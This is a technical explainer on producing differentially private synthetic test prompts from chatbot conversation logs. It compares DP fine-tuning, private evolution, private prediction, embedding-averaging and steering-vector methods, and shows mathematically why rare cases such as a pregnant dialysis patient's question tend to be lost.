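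Yu and colleagues froze the model's 13 billion parameters and trained only small added matrices called low-rank adapters (LoRA), with 13.1 million parameters in total. The noise added across these parameters at each step has a length of about $0.405 \times \sqrt{13.1\text{ million}} \approx 1{,}470$. The clipped gradients of 4,096 records add up to a length of at most 2,048, and only if they all point the same way. The model still learns because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the gradient from patterns that many records share keeps adding up.

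Private training needs large batches because the noise does not shrink with the batch. The researchers used batches of 64 when training without privacy. If the gradients in such a batch were clipped, their sum would have a length of at most 32, while the noise at the same noise multiplier would still have a length of 1,470. Training all 13 billion parameters would raise the length of the noise to about 46,000.

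Stronger privacy doesn't require a proportional increase in noise. Yu and colleagues raised the noise multiplier only from 0.81 to 1.11 to bring epsilon down from 5.94 to 2.86.

### Drawing prompts and steering them

After training, the developer draws prompts from the model as from any other language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks an end marker. The trained model is itself a DP output, so drawing prompts from it causes no further privacy loss, and the developer could publish the model and let testers draw their own.

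Sampling programs often leave out the least likely tokens because these can make a text incoherent. At each position, Yu and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This is sensible for ordinary use, but it can exclude rare words from a test set. If the name of a rare drug falls in the excluded 5% wherever it could appear, the generator will never write it, even in 30 million prompts. Sampling from the full distribution avoids this problem but produces more garbled prompts.

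Developers can also steer what the generator writes. During training, they put a label called a control code in front of each text. Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, put "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0" in front of a restaurant-site review. The model then learns the probability of a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ given its code $c$:

$$\Pr(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c).$$

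To produce a new five-star review of a bar, the developer gives the model the code for such reviews and lets it continue the text. The share of texts with each code is also private information. Yue and colleagues used the exact shares for simplicity, but a real release would have to add noise to them, which has little downside.

Researchers developed this method on reviews before anyone applied it to chatbot logs. Mattern, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing*, wanted to let companies share text with outside consultants and researchers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on film and product reviews, using plain instructions as codes, and added a penalty when the model assigned a high probability to a review under the wrong instruction. A classifier trained on their synthetic film reviews at epsilon = 3 correctly classified 89.1% of real reviews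 as positive or negative, against 90.9% for one trained on 5,000 real reviews. When the generator was fine-tuned on only 25 real reviews, the classifier's accuracy was still 82.8%. Twenty-five reviews contain little information, so most of this ability probably came from GPT-2's earlier training on public text.

Yue and colleagues used a larger dataset of 1.9 million Yelp reviews, with epsilon = 4. A classifier trained on their synthetic reviews predicted star ratings with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for real reviews and 70.9% for synthetic reviews made without privacy. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing real text with synthetic text rather than from the noise. They also found that DP-trained models generated shorter texts than the originals.

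Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, improved the training. They excluded the control code from the loss, since the developer always supplies it and the model doesn't need to learn to write it. They also found that training low-rank adapters instead of all the parameters raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic text by up to 11 percentage points. Training fewer parameters adds less noise, which is probably part of the reason but not all of it, because another method trained far fewer parameters than the adapters and performed worse.

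Kurakin and colleagues also found that GPT-2's original training data contained some of the film reviews that earlier studies had treated as private, so the model could have memorized them before any noise was added. To avoid this, they removed every overlapping passage of 50 or more tokens from the public data and trained their own base model. If a chatbot company has already trained its models on user conversations, fine-tuning one of those models with DP doesn't protect those conversations. The company should start from a model that wasn't trained on the logs.

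Control codes could help with the rare cases that safety testers care about. A developer could label each conversation by topic, generate extra prompts for risky topics, and give each failure on those prompts less weight, as the previous section described. But a code can only make the generator produce the kinds of prompts it has learned. If the code "medicines in pregnancy" covers thousands of ordinary questions and two from dialysis patients, generating more prompts with that code will mostly produce ordinary questions.

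### Generating chatbot instructions

Yu and colleagues were concerned about a different group of outsiders, the workers AI companies pay to read users' requests and write or rate answers. They wanted to give these workers synthetic requests, which they called instructions, and use the results to train chatbots rather than test them.

The training data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations. The researchers kept only the first user message of each English conversation. They removed conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged or that contained redacted names, then removed duplicates and near-duplicates. They also deleted a strange group of more than 16,000 requests, most of them for articles about the chemical industry. About 200,000 instructions remained, and the researchers used 180,000 of them for training.

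These choices suit a training set better than a test set. The generator was not trained on the flagged conversations, the ones a safety tester would most want. Removing duplicates also changed how common each kind of request was, and a misbehavior rate depends on those proportions.

After fine-tuning with the settings in the worked example, Yu and colleagues drew a million synthetic instructions. Some kinds were too common and others too rare, so the researchers added a second stage to correct the proportions:

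1. An embedding model turns each synthetic instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A clustering program sorts the synthetic instructions into 1,000 groups. This uses only DP output, so it costs no privacy.
3. Each real instruction casts one vote for the group closest to it in meaning.
4. The program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each group's vote count.
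5. It draws synthetic instructions from each group in proportion to the noisy counts, until it has 180,000.

The group with the most votes contained questions about programming in Python, while the one with the fewest contained gibberish.

This stage raised the total epsilon only from 5.94 to 5.98, because the program uses the real data once and each instruction changes a single count by one. The average group receives 180 votes, so noise of about 10 changes its count only slightly, but in a group with five votes the noise is larger than the count. Finer groups would describe the logs in more detail but leave fewer votes in each, and in the researchers' tests the benefit leveled off or reversed as the number of groups grew.

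The table shows how well this worked. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which compares how real and synthetic texts are distributed across groups of similar meaning. Its maximum is 1. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the instructions to those of a baseline model trained on FLAN, a public collection of language exercises. Both models answered the same 800 real test instructions.

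| Training instructions | Epsilon | Similarity to real instructions | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real, no privacy | none | not reported | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 5.98 | 0.975 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 2.91 | 0.967 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, not resampled | 5.94 | 0.912 | 62.7% |
| Real, model trained with DP | 5.94 | not reported | 60.7% |
| FLAN | none | 0.124 | 50% (baseline) |

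Synthetic instructions were nearly as good for training as real ones. Resampling the synthetic instructions to correct their proportions helped more than doubling epsilon, since resampled instructions at an epsilon of 2.91 beat uncorrected ones at 5.94. Synthetic and real instructions also gave similar results in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score higher.

The similarity scores overstate the improvement. They are computed by grouping texts with the same embedding model that the resampling stage uses, so resampling partly optimizes the scores. A separate comparison of word frequencies showed a smaller gain, from 0.942 to 0.961.

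For a test set, resampling has a more serious limit, because it can make a kind of prompt more common only if the generator has already written some. If none of the million synthetic instructions mentions dialysis, real dialysis questions will count toward the nearest group, perhaps general questions about kidney disease, and the final set will contain slightly more of those. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure whether any model misbehaves equally often on the real and synthetic instructions. A high win rate shows that a model trained on the synthetic set learns to answer typical requests, which can happen even if the set contains no unusual ones.

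They found that a generator trained with a very low clipping threshold wrote shorter instructions. This is probably because a long text has more tokens contributing to its loss, so its gradient tends to be larger and clipping shrinks it more. A user who pastes in a whole lab report would therefore influence the generator less per word than one who asks a one-line question.

The researchers chose the threshold and other settings by comparing synthetic instructions with real ones, and the reported epsilon doesn't include the privacy loss from these comparisons. They suggest tuning on public data instead. Repeating the search on FLAN gave the same settings except for the clipping threshold.

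### Protecting users instead of single messages

The guarantee in Yu and colleagues' study covers one instruction, which Ponomareva and colleagues consider too little for most real applications. A developer who fine-tunes on chat logs has several ways to protect everything a user wrote.

The simplest way to guarantee privacy per user is to cap each user's conversations before training and leave DP-SGD unchanged. Under group privacy, with a cap of five conversations, an epsilon of 6 per user requires an epsilon of about 1.2 per conversation, and therefore much more noise. Ponomareva and colleagues describe newer accounting methods for DP-SGD that allow several records per user with less noise than group privacy requires. They report that the median number of records per user is a reasonable starting point for the cap.

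Another approach puts the user in the place of the record. At each step, the program draws a random set of users instead of conversations. For each user $u$ it takes $k$ of their conversations, averages the gradients, and clips the average:

$$\bar g_u = \operatorname{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_{u,j}\right).$$

The rest of DP-SGD stays the same. Someone with 200 conversations about a divorce can now change the model no more in one step than someone who asked a single question. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares this approach with group privacy and examines which of a user's records to select, but it uses the same $k$ for every user.

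Whether sampling users or sampling capped records works better depends on the data, epsilon and the available computing power. Ponomareva and colleagues report that sampling users often gives better models for the same amount of computation, especially when users' data differ widely and epsilon is small. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which sampling records did better when users had few examples each or computing power was scarce. Chat logs mix many light users with a few very heavy ones whose interests differ, which probably favors sampling users if the developer has enough computing power. However, the developer would have to modify the training software, because the well-known libraries support only guarantees for single examples.

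### Current practice

Recent work uses newer models and more computing power, but the method is largely the same. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on about 200,000 texts per collection. They trained for 3,000 steps, using larger adapters than Yu and colleagues did and batches 16 times as large as in their own non-private training. Private training took about 5.3 times as much computation as non-private training.

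Much of the extra computation and memory goes to computing a separate gradient for each record, which ordinary training avoids. Ghost clipping saves memory by finding the length of each gradient without storing the gradient. Programs can also process a large batch in pieces and add the noise once at the end. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on 32 A100 graphics processors, with hardware and models much older than today's, so the cost is modest for a large AI company but can be an obstacle for others.

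Ponomareva and colleagues consider an epsilon of up to 10 reasonable, and they consider a guarantee above 10 almost meaningless by itself. For large language models trained on text, they don't think values of 1 or below are practical yet. If a developer adds a resampling stage, they suggest giving most of the privacy budget to fine-tuning, for example an epsilon of 9 out of 10.

The reported epsilon can also be wrong. Standard accounting assumes that every step draws an independent random batch, but many programs shuffle the records once and then process them in order. Researchers often ignore this difference, and the true epsilon can be up to four times the reported one. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues avoided the problem by using random batches with a maximum size and accounting designed for such batches.

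Another common shortcut, packing, joins several short texts into one long training example. The program then clips the gradient of the whole example instead of each conversation's gradient, so the usual privacy calculation no longer gives the right guarantee for a conversation. Some packing methods also split a conversation across two examples, which lets it influence the model twice. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off unless the developer adjusts the noise and the privacy calculation.

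Length remains a problem for conversation prefixes. Most published work generates texts of at most a few hundred tokens, and Yu and colleagues generated only opening messages. A prefix that ends with a user's fourth message also contains three replies from the old model, which are usually much longer than the messages. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training with DP on real instructions and replies together gave worse results than training on synthetic instructions, and they suspect the long replies were why. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest splitting long texts into overlapping pieces, but a generator trained that way might produce a fourth message that is inconsistent with the first, in which the user said she was pregnant.

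Fine-tuning also needs a lot of data. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it for collections of more than about 10,000 records and advise against it below 5,000. A company with a popular chatbot can easily have enough logs overall, but perhaps not for a new product or a less common language.

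## Generating prompts without training on the logs

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's parameters, a lot of computing power and thousands of records. Other methods leave a public model (one whose training data did not include the logs) unchanged and use the logs only to select or steer its output.

### Voting on a public model's texts

Private evolution works like selective breeding. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, on the expectation that a large public model will sometimes produce something close to the private data by itself. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE:

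1. The public model writes a pool of candidate texts from a general request, such as a request for a five-star restaurant review.
2. As in Yu and colleagues' resampling stage, each private record casts one vote, here for the single candidate closest to it in meaning.
3. The program adds Gaussian noise to every candidate's vote count.
4. It keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts and asks the public model for variations of each, for example by blanking out half the words and having the model fill them in.
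5. The winners and their variations form the next pool, and the program returns to step 2.

The public model never receives a private record, so a developer can use another company's model through its programming interface (API) without sending that company any logs.

Suppose the logs hold 1,000 questions about medicines, the pool holds ten candidates, and the program keeps five. The noise has a standard deviation of 15.

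| Candidate question | Votes | Votes with noise | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cough syrup dose for a child | 240 | 246 | yes |
| Side effects of an antidepressant | 190 | 179 | yes |
| Alcohol with antibiotics | 170 | 189 | yes |
| Medicines in pregnancy | 130 | 134 | yes |
| Best tablet for a headache | 110 | 93 | yes |
| Whether to take vitamin D | 80 | 89 | no |
| When to take blood pressure tablets | 50 | 42 | no |
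| Painkillers with kidney disease | 20 | 6 | no |
| A dog that swallowed a tablet | 8 | 29 | no |
| A poem about a pharmacist | 2 | 14 | no |

The public model now writes one variation of each winner, which brings the pool back to ten. The noise barely affected the popular questions, but it put the poem ahead of the kidney question.

Suppose one of the 1,000 questions came from a pregnant dialysis patient. Her vote probably went to the general question about pregnancy, which would have won anyway. If a later variation mentioned dialysis, it might get only her vote. With noise of 15, that variation would be kept only by chance.

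The privacy accounting is simple because each record changes one count by one in each round. Running $T$ rounds with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the same privacy guarantee as running one round with noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Xie and colleagues ran ten rounds on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, using a standard deviation of 15.34 to reach epsilon = 1 and 4.24 to reach epsilon = 4.

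Noise of this size matters more when the logs are small. One experiment used 8,396 reviews of scientific papers and a pool of about 8,000 candidates, so each candidate received roughly one vote on average. The noise at epsilon = 1 had a standard deviation of 11.6, so many candidates with no votes must have outranked candidates with several. The votes still helped somewhat. A classifier trained on the synthetic reviews identified a paper's research area 41.9% of the time, compared with 34.4% when GPT-3.5 wrote the reviews without any private data and 45.4% when the votes had no noise.

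For medical abstracts, the choice of public model mattered far more than the votes. The scores measure how well a small model trained on the synthetic abstracts predicted the next word of real ones. GPT-3.5 scored 29.7% without private data and 30.1% after ten rounds of voting at epsilon = 1. Because voting can only choose among texts that the public model can write, GPT-2 Large, which has less medical knowledge, reached only 25.1% with private evolution. It reached 28.9% with DP fine-tuning.

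Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the first pool can also consist of public data similar to the private data. For chatbot logs, this could be WildChat, whose real prompts may include requests that no model would generate.

Aug-PE needs one adjustment before it can estimate a misbehavior rate. The original method draws candidates in proportion to their votes, which produces many duplicates. Aug-PE avoids them by keeping each top candidate once, so in the example the cough syrup question counts no more than the headache question. Further rounds partly correct this, because popular subjects collect more surviving variations, but they don't guarantee that the final proportions match the logs. A developer could weight each prompt by its noisy vote count without any further loss of privacy.

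Private evolution takes little compute for small test sets. Xie and colleagues needed 27 to 139 GPU hours to produce 100,000 synthetic reviews, depending on the number of variations. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large with DP took 1,764 GPU hours, but the fine-tuned model could then write another 100,000 reviews in 7 GPU hours.

### Combining many prompts token by token

Another approach is to put the private records in the public model's prompts and control its output. If the developer prompts the model with one record and asks for a similar one, the model may repeat the private details. In private prediction, the program runs many such prompts in parallel, each with a different record, and combines the model's predictions for each token.

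A language model gives each possible next token $x$ a score $z(x)$, called a logit. The token's weight is $e^{z(x)/\tau}$, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. This calculation is called softmax. Raising the temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random by making the probabilities more equal.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, use the following procedure:

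1. Divide the records into separate batches of about $s$ records each.
2. For every record in a batch, have the model score all possible next tokens.
3. Shift and clip each set of scores so that they lie between $-c$ and $c$.
4. Average the clipped scores across the batch and draw one token from the softmax of the averages.
5. Add this token to the text in every prompt and repeat.

The program adds no noise to the averaged scores, because drawing the token at random already provides privacy. This follows from the exponential mechanism, a standard DP method for choosing one item from a list. If each option $x$ has a score $u(x)$, and one record can change any score by at most $\Delta$, the mechanism picks $x$ with probability proportional to

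$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, u(x)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

Softmax has the same form. The averaged logit is the score, and one record can change it by at most $\Delta = c/s$. Setting $\varepsilon/(2\Delta)$ equal to $1/\tau$ gives the privacy cost of one token:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{token}} = \frac{2c}{s\tau}.$$

Amin and colleagues got good results with $s = 250$, $c = 10$ and $\tau = 2$, which gives an epsilon of 0.04 per token. Removing one record changes an averaged logit by at most 0.04, or 0.02 after division by the temperature. The chosen token's weight and the sum of all the weights can therefore each change by a factor of at most $e^{0.02}$, which together can change the token's probability by about 4%.

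The privacy loss from each token adds up over a text, and simple addition gives an epsilon of 4 for 100 tokens. Tighter accounting lowers this to about 1.1 at delta = $10^{-6}$, and gives about 3.5 for 1,000 tokens. Losses from different batches do not add up, because each record is in only one batch (a rule called parallel composition).

The number of prompts is therefore limited. A million conversations make 4,000 batches of 250. If each batch produces 1,000 tokens, or ten prompts of 100 tokens, the test set has 40,000 prompts at an epsilon of about 3.5. The developer can't make more without adding logs or accepting a higher epsilon.

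The averaging also determines which details reach the synthetic text. Suppose each record that mentions dialysis moves that word's score from the bottom of the allowed range to the top. One such record in a batch of 250 raises the word's weight by about 4%. With 25 records the weight can rise 2.7-fold, and with 125 about 150-fold. If most of a batch concerns a product launched last week, the synthetic text can name it even though the public model never saw the name in training. Private evolution could do this only if the name was already in the pool or the model guessed it.

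It therefore helps to put similar records in the same batch. Amin and colleagues group them by label, such as the topic of a news article. Their privacy proof requires that a record's batch depend only on that record, for example through a hash of its text. They disclose that their program does not meet this requirement, because it shuffled the records into batches of equal size.

### Free tokens and the sparse vector technique

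Much of any text is predictable without private data. For example, most people could guess the next word after "Thank you for your". Amin and colleagues use the sparse vector technique to avoid using privacy budget on such tokens. This DP method allows many yes-or-no questions but uses budget only for the ones answered "yes".

Before each token, the program also runs the public model on a prompt that contains no private record. It measures how far the batch's average prediction is from this public prediction, adds noise to the distance, and compares the result with a noisy threshold. If the result is below the threshold, the program draws the next token from the public prediction, which uses none of the privacy budget. Otherwise it draws a private token, which uses some of the budget, and adds fresh noise to the threshold.

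If $r$ is the number of private tokens per batch and $\sigma$ sets the noise in the comparisons, the total cost is

$$\rho = r\left(\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{c}{s\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{2}{(s\sigma)^2}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The first term accounts for the privacy loss from drawing the private tokens, and the second for the loss from the comparisons. Public tokens don't appear in the formula, so a batch can produce any number of them without adding to the loss.

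The saving is largest for text with a fixed format. Amin and colleagues generated movie records in JSON, a common format for structured data, at epsilon = 1. The sparse vector technique raised the number of records from about 94 to 893 and the share in valid JSON from 80.6% to 95.5%. Tool calls also have fixed formats, so they could benefit too.

The technique makes rare content harder to reproduce. One record in a batch of 250 can change the measured distance by at most 0.004, while the researchers set thresholds of 0.9 and 1.5. A single dialysis question will therefore almost never cause the program to draw a private token, and the public model will write that part of the text.

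A typical failure of private prediction is gibberish. Raising the temperature lowers the privacy loss from each token but makes gibberish more likely. Without the sparse vector technique, raising the temperature from 2 to 2.5 reduced the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 80.6% to 4.9%.

Amin and colleagues found that fine-tuning still gave better results on large datasets, but private prediction did better with only 1,024 news articles and epsilon = 1. A language model given 16 synthetic articles as examples classified real articles correctly 80.1% of the time when the examples came from private prediction and 68.1% when they came from a fine-tuned generator. Private prediction could help a developer who has too few logs for fine-tuning.

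### Making private prediction cheaper

With 250 records per batch, every token takes 250 runs of the model. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, reduce this by clipping only what a record adds to the public prediction. For a batch of $B$ records, the combined score is

$$\bar z = z_{\text{public}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\operatorname{clip}_C\,(z_i - z_{\text{public}}).$$

Most of a logit reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the public prediction already contains. The differences from that prediction are much smaller, so a clipping limit of about 1 is enough where the earlier method needs about 8. A lower limit gives the same privacy with fewer records. In tests on hospital discharge notes, InvisibleInk matched the quality of Amin and colleagues' method with about one-eighth of the computation. Each batch produces one text, so a million conversations in batches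 of seven would give at most about 143,000 prompts.

InvisibleInk also prevents gibberish by choosing only from likely tokens. These are the public model's top 100 or so tokens and those just below the cutoff, usually about ten more. The list depends only on the public model, so building it uses none of the privacy budget.

Both changes keep the output close to what the public model would have written. Even if every record in the batch contains a word, InvisibleInk can raise that word's weight only 2.7-fold with a clipping limit and temperature of 1, whereas Amin and colleagues' method can raise it about 22,000-fold. If the name of a new drug isn't among the public model's 110 or so most likely tokens at that point, InvisibleInk can't write it.

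For the discharge notes, text written without any private notes scored 68.6 on the MAUVE similarity scale, here from 0 to 100. With 31 notes per batch, InvisibleInk scored 69.2 at epsilon = 1 and 75.0 at epsilon = 10. Vinod and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method falls back on the public model when the privacy budget is small, since other methods then produce nonsense or nothing. For a test set, this is also a risk, because developers can overlook that fluent prompts contain almost nothing from the logs. They should compare the prompts with ones that the public model writes without the logs.

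### Averaging records by meaning

Fre-E2T, short for "frequent embedding to text", is the algorithm behind the two-server system by Bao and colleagues. It also works when one company holds all the logs:

1. An embedding model turns each record into a long list of numbers. A random projection shortens the list to 20 numbers while roughly preserving distances, and a randomly placed grid divides the resulting space into cells.
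2. The program picks a random sample of the records, counts how many fall in each cell, and discards cells with counts below a threshold.
3. In each remaining cell, it averages the original embeddings of the sampled records and adds Gaussian noise.
4. A model called Vec2Text converts each noisy average back into text, and a language model can paraphrase the result.

Only steps 2 and 3 use any of the privacy budget, and their epsilons add up. In step 2, random sampling and the threshold together hide whether any one record is present, so the counts need no noise. In step 3, the noise has to hide the largest difference one record could make. Records in the same cell are almost certainly close together, so this takes far less noise than if they could be anywhere in the space. The small chance that two distant records share a cell is included in delta.

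This method is designed to remove rare cases. If the program samples 10% of the records and requires a count of at least 10 in each cell, a cell needs about 100 records to have a roughly even chance of being kept. This is how Bao and colleagues meet their added requirement that the output avoid rare texts. Removing rare cases protects the dialysis patient, but it also keeps her question out of the test set.

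It can also lose questions that many people ask. Let $r$ be the distance within which two texts count as similar. Under the default grid settings, Bao and colleagues' formula implies that two texts $0.1r$ apart share a cell about 44% of the time, and two texts $0.5r$ apart only about 1% of the time. Three hundred differently worded questions about one drug could fall into so many cells that none reaches the threshold.

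Averaging also loses details. If a hundred people ask about the same drug at different doses, their average embedding doesn't represent any particular dose, so the reconstructed question may contain an invented dose.

### Steering a model toward the logs

*EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the logs as a direction in the language model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers the model uses to represent a text while processing it. The method computes the average hidden state of each private text and subtracts that of a synthetic text with the same label. It clips these differences, averages them over about 500 private texts per label, and adds noise. During generation, it adds the resulting vector to the model's hidden states, which pushes the output toward the style and content of the private data.

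The formal guarantee covers the noisy vectors and one earlier step, in which private records vote for two synthetic texts to serve as examples in the prompt. Everything after that is free, so the developer can generate any number of texts of any length. The total cost is

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{examples}} + \ln\!\big(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon_{\text{vector}}} - 1)\big),$$

where $q$ is the share of the records that the program samples to make the vectors. With 4% of the records, an epsilon of 5 for the vectors and 0.1 for the examples, the total is about 2.

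As in private evolution, noise in the vote for the examples can select a candidate that received no votes. In *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark of private text generators, the researchers chose the number of candidates to minimize the chance of this.

At epsilon = 5, EPSVec scored 72.3 for similarity to real film reviews, against 14.9 for a newer version of private prediction. On Yelp, which has far more data, private prediction scored higher, 69.8 to 62.9. The comparison didn't include DP fine-tuning. A single average direction can convey what users have in common, such as writing short, irritable messages about medicines, but little about individual details, such as one user being on dialysis.

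### Rewriting individual records

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) presents RPSG, a method that looks better for rare cases. RPSG starts from individual private records, called seeds, and removes obvious personal details such as phone numbers. A model then writes several versions of each seed that are more abstract, and RPSG scores each version by its similarity to the original. It adds noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. A language model then writes variations, and filters remove those that are too close to a seed or seem memorized.

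The formal guarantee covers only the noisy choice between versions. All the versions come from the same private record, so if each describes a pregnant woman on dialysis, choosing one at random doesn't hide her. A later filter also compares the output with the private records without adding noise. The whole pipeline therefore isn't differentially private, whatever epsilon the developer sets for the choice.

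The results fit this reading. For the study's 8,948 Reddit posts, the noise at epsilon = 1 has a standard deviation of about 4.8, while the scores range only from 0 to 1, so the choice is almost random. Yet the synthetic text was about as useful at epsilon = 1 as at epsilon = 4, so the private information must come mostly from the versions themselves. The other protections are empirical, and Ma and Rajtmajer acknowledge that someone might rebuild a person's profile from rare details repeated across several synthetic texts.

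### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | What the guarantee covers | Number of prompts | Content the public model would not write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-PE | API | All use of the logs | Unlimited, as variations of the winners | Only if the first pool contains it |
| Private prediction | Token scores | All use of the logs | Limited by logs and budget | Yes, if many records in a batch share it |
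| InvisibleInk | Token scores | All use of the logs | One per batch | Very little |
| Fre-E2T | Embedding model and matching Vec2Text model | All use of the logs | One per crowded cell, plus paraphrases | Only what Vec2Text can reconstruct |
| EPSVec | Hidden states | All use of the logs | Unlimited | Style and broad subject matter |
| RPSG | API | One choice per record | Variations of each seed | Yes, but without DP protection |

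A large AI company has full access to its own models, so the access column matters mainly to smaller firms that build products on another company's models. With private prediction and EPSVec, the model processes the raw records, so it has to run somewhere the developer trusts.

The kind of public model also affects how realistic the prompts are. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained model's film reviews had far less varied openings, and a language model judge rated them as better written than real ones. With EPSVec at epsilon = 3, the base model scored 67.8 for similarity and the instruction-trained model 7.8. Such polished prompts could help a candidate model recognize that it is being tested. Aug-PE is especially prone to this problem because it needs a model that can rephrase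 text or fill in blanks on request. EPSVec can use a base model, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues also had another model discard low-quality texts. In a test set, this step might remove the half-finished, misspelled messages that real users send.

Length matters most for private prediction. A conversation prefix with four user messages and three long replies might have 1,000 tokens, which would use up a batch's allowance in the earlier example. A million conversations would then give 4,000 prefixes instead of 40,000 short prompts. The sparse vector technique might reduce this loss, since a chatbot's replies are probably easier to predict than its users' messages.

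## What the mathematics allows for rare cases

Most of the generators described so far tend to lose rare prompts. Some of that loss is specific to their methods, but some comes from differential privacy itself and would affect any future method.

Suppose a developer has a million conversations, each from a different user. In 30 of them, a pregnant dialysis patient asks about the same drug, and the candidate model always gives dangerous advice. These conversations alone give the model a failure rate of 0.003%. The developer wants to protect each conversation with epsilon = 1 and delta = $10^{-6}$.

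### How the guarantee weakens for groups

The definition of DP limits the effect of one record. To find the limit for $k$ similar records, remove them one at a time. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the synthetic test set contains a question about this drug when $k$ conversations in the log ask about it. The definition gives

$$p_k \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{k-1} + \delta ,$$

and applying it $k$ times gives the group privacy bound:

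$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} .$$

Suppose a generator that has seen none of these conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of writing such a question. One conversation can raise that chance to at most 3.7 in a million, and ten can raise it to at most 3.5%. For 30 conversations, the factor $e^{30}$ is about ten trillion, so the bound is far above 1 and no longer restricts the probability. Vadhan (2017) points out in the tutorial *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that the guarantee becomes meaningless for groups larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, which is about 14 here.

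The bound also depends on $p_0$, the chance that the question would appear anyway. A public model with some medical knowledge may write it without the logs, and DP doesn't prevent that. But if only one user had asked about the drug, a generator that included the question 90% of the time would have to include it at least 73% of the time without that user's conversation. DP therefore rules out a test set that reliably contains one-off requests nobody could have guessed, but allows one that contains requests made by 30 people.

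### Counting a category that someone has named

Suppose a tester already suspects a problem with this drug and asks how many conversations mention it. The developer can count them and add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$. Adding or removing one conversation changes the true count by 1. Shifting the distribution by 1 changes its density by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ at every point, so the noisy count satisfies DP even with delta = 0.

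The noise added to a count has a scale of $1/\varepsilon$, and the chance that it exceeds $t/\varepsilon$ in either direction is $e^{-t}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a true count of 30 therefore has a 95% chance of being published as a number between 27 and 33. The noise is the same whether those 30 conversations come from a log of a thousand or a billion.

Counting more categories makes each count less reliable if one conversation can fall into several of them. If a conversation can fall into ten categories, the noise on each count has to be ten times as large, and the 95% range becomes 0 to 60. If each conversation belongs to only one category, the developer can count any number of categories at the original noise level.

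The program that sorts conversations into categories may cause larger errors than the noise does. If it wrongly assigns one in 10,000 conversations to this category, it adds about 100 false cases to the 30 real ones.

### Finding a category that nobody has named

A count doesn't help if no tester has thought of the drug. If the developer instead added noise to the count of every possible category, such as every five-word phrase, phrases that nobody had written would outrank a real one with a count of 30. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such phrases, nearly all of which appear in no conversation, and the largest of that many random noise values would exceed 50.

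The usual solution is to count only the categories that occur in the log, add noise to each count, and release a category only if its noisy count reaches a threshold. This procedure requires a delta above zero, because releasing a category reveals that at least one conversation contains it.

To find the threshold $\tau$, suppose a category occurs in a single conversation. Without that conversation, the program could never release the category. With it, the program may therefore release the category with probability at most $\delta$. The noisy count is 1 plus Laplace noise, so the condition is

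$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon(\tau - 1)} \le \delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tau = 1 + \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(2\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon} .$$

For epsilon = 1 and delta = $10^{-6}$, the threshold is about 14. For a category that can appear in the output only if it was in the log, the table compares its probability of appearing under this method with the maximum that DP allows under any method. The maximum comes from applying the definition of DP in both directions, one conversation at a time.

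| Conversations in the category | Upper limit for any DP method | Noisy count with a threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 14 | 70% | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The simple method comes close to the limit. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a close variant that uses truncated noise is nearly optimal in most settings. A better algorithm therefore can't do much for a category with five conversations, and a category with 30 is almost certain to survive. Methods that are exactly optimal for choosing categories can release only the names, whereas adding noise lets the developer publish the counts too.

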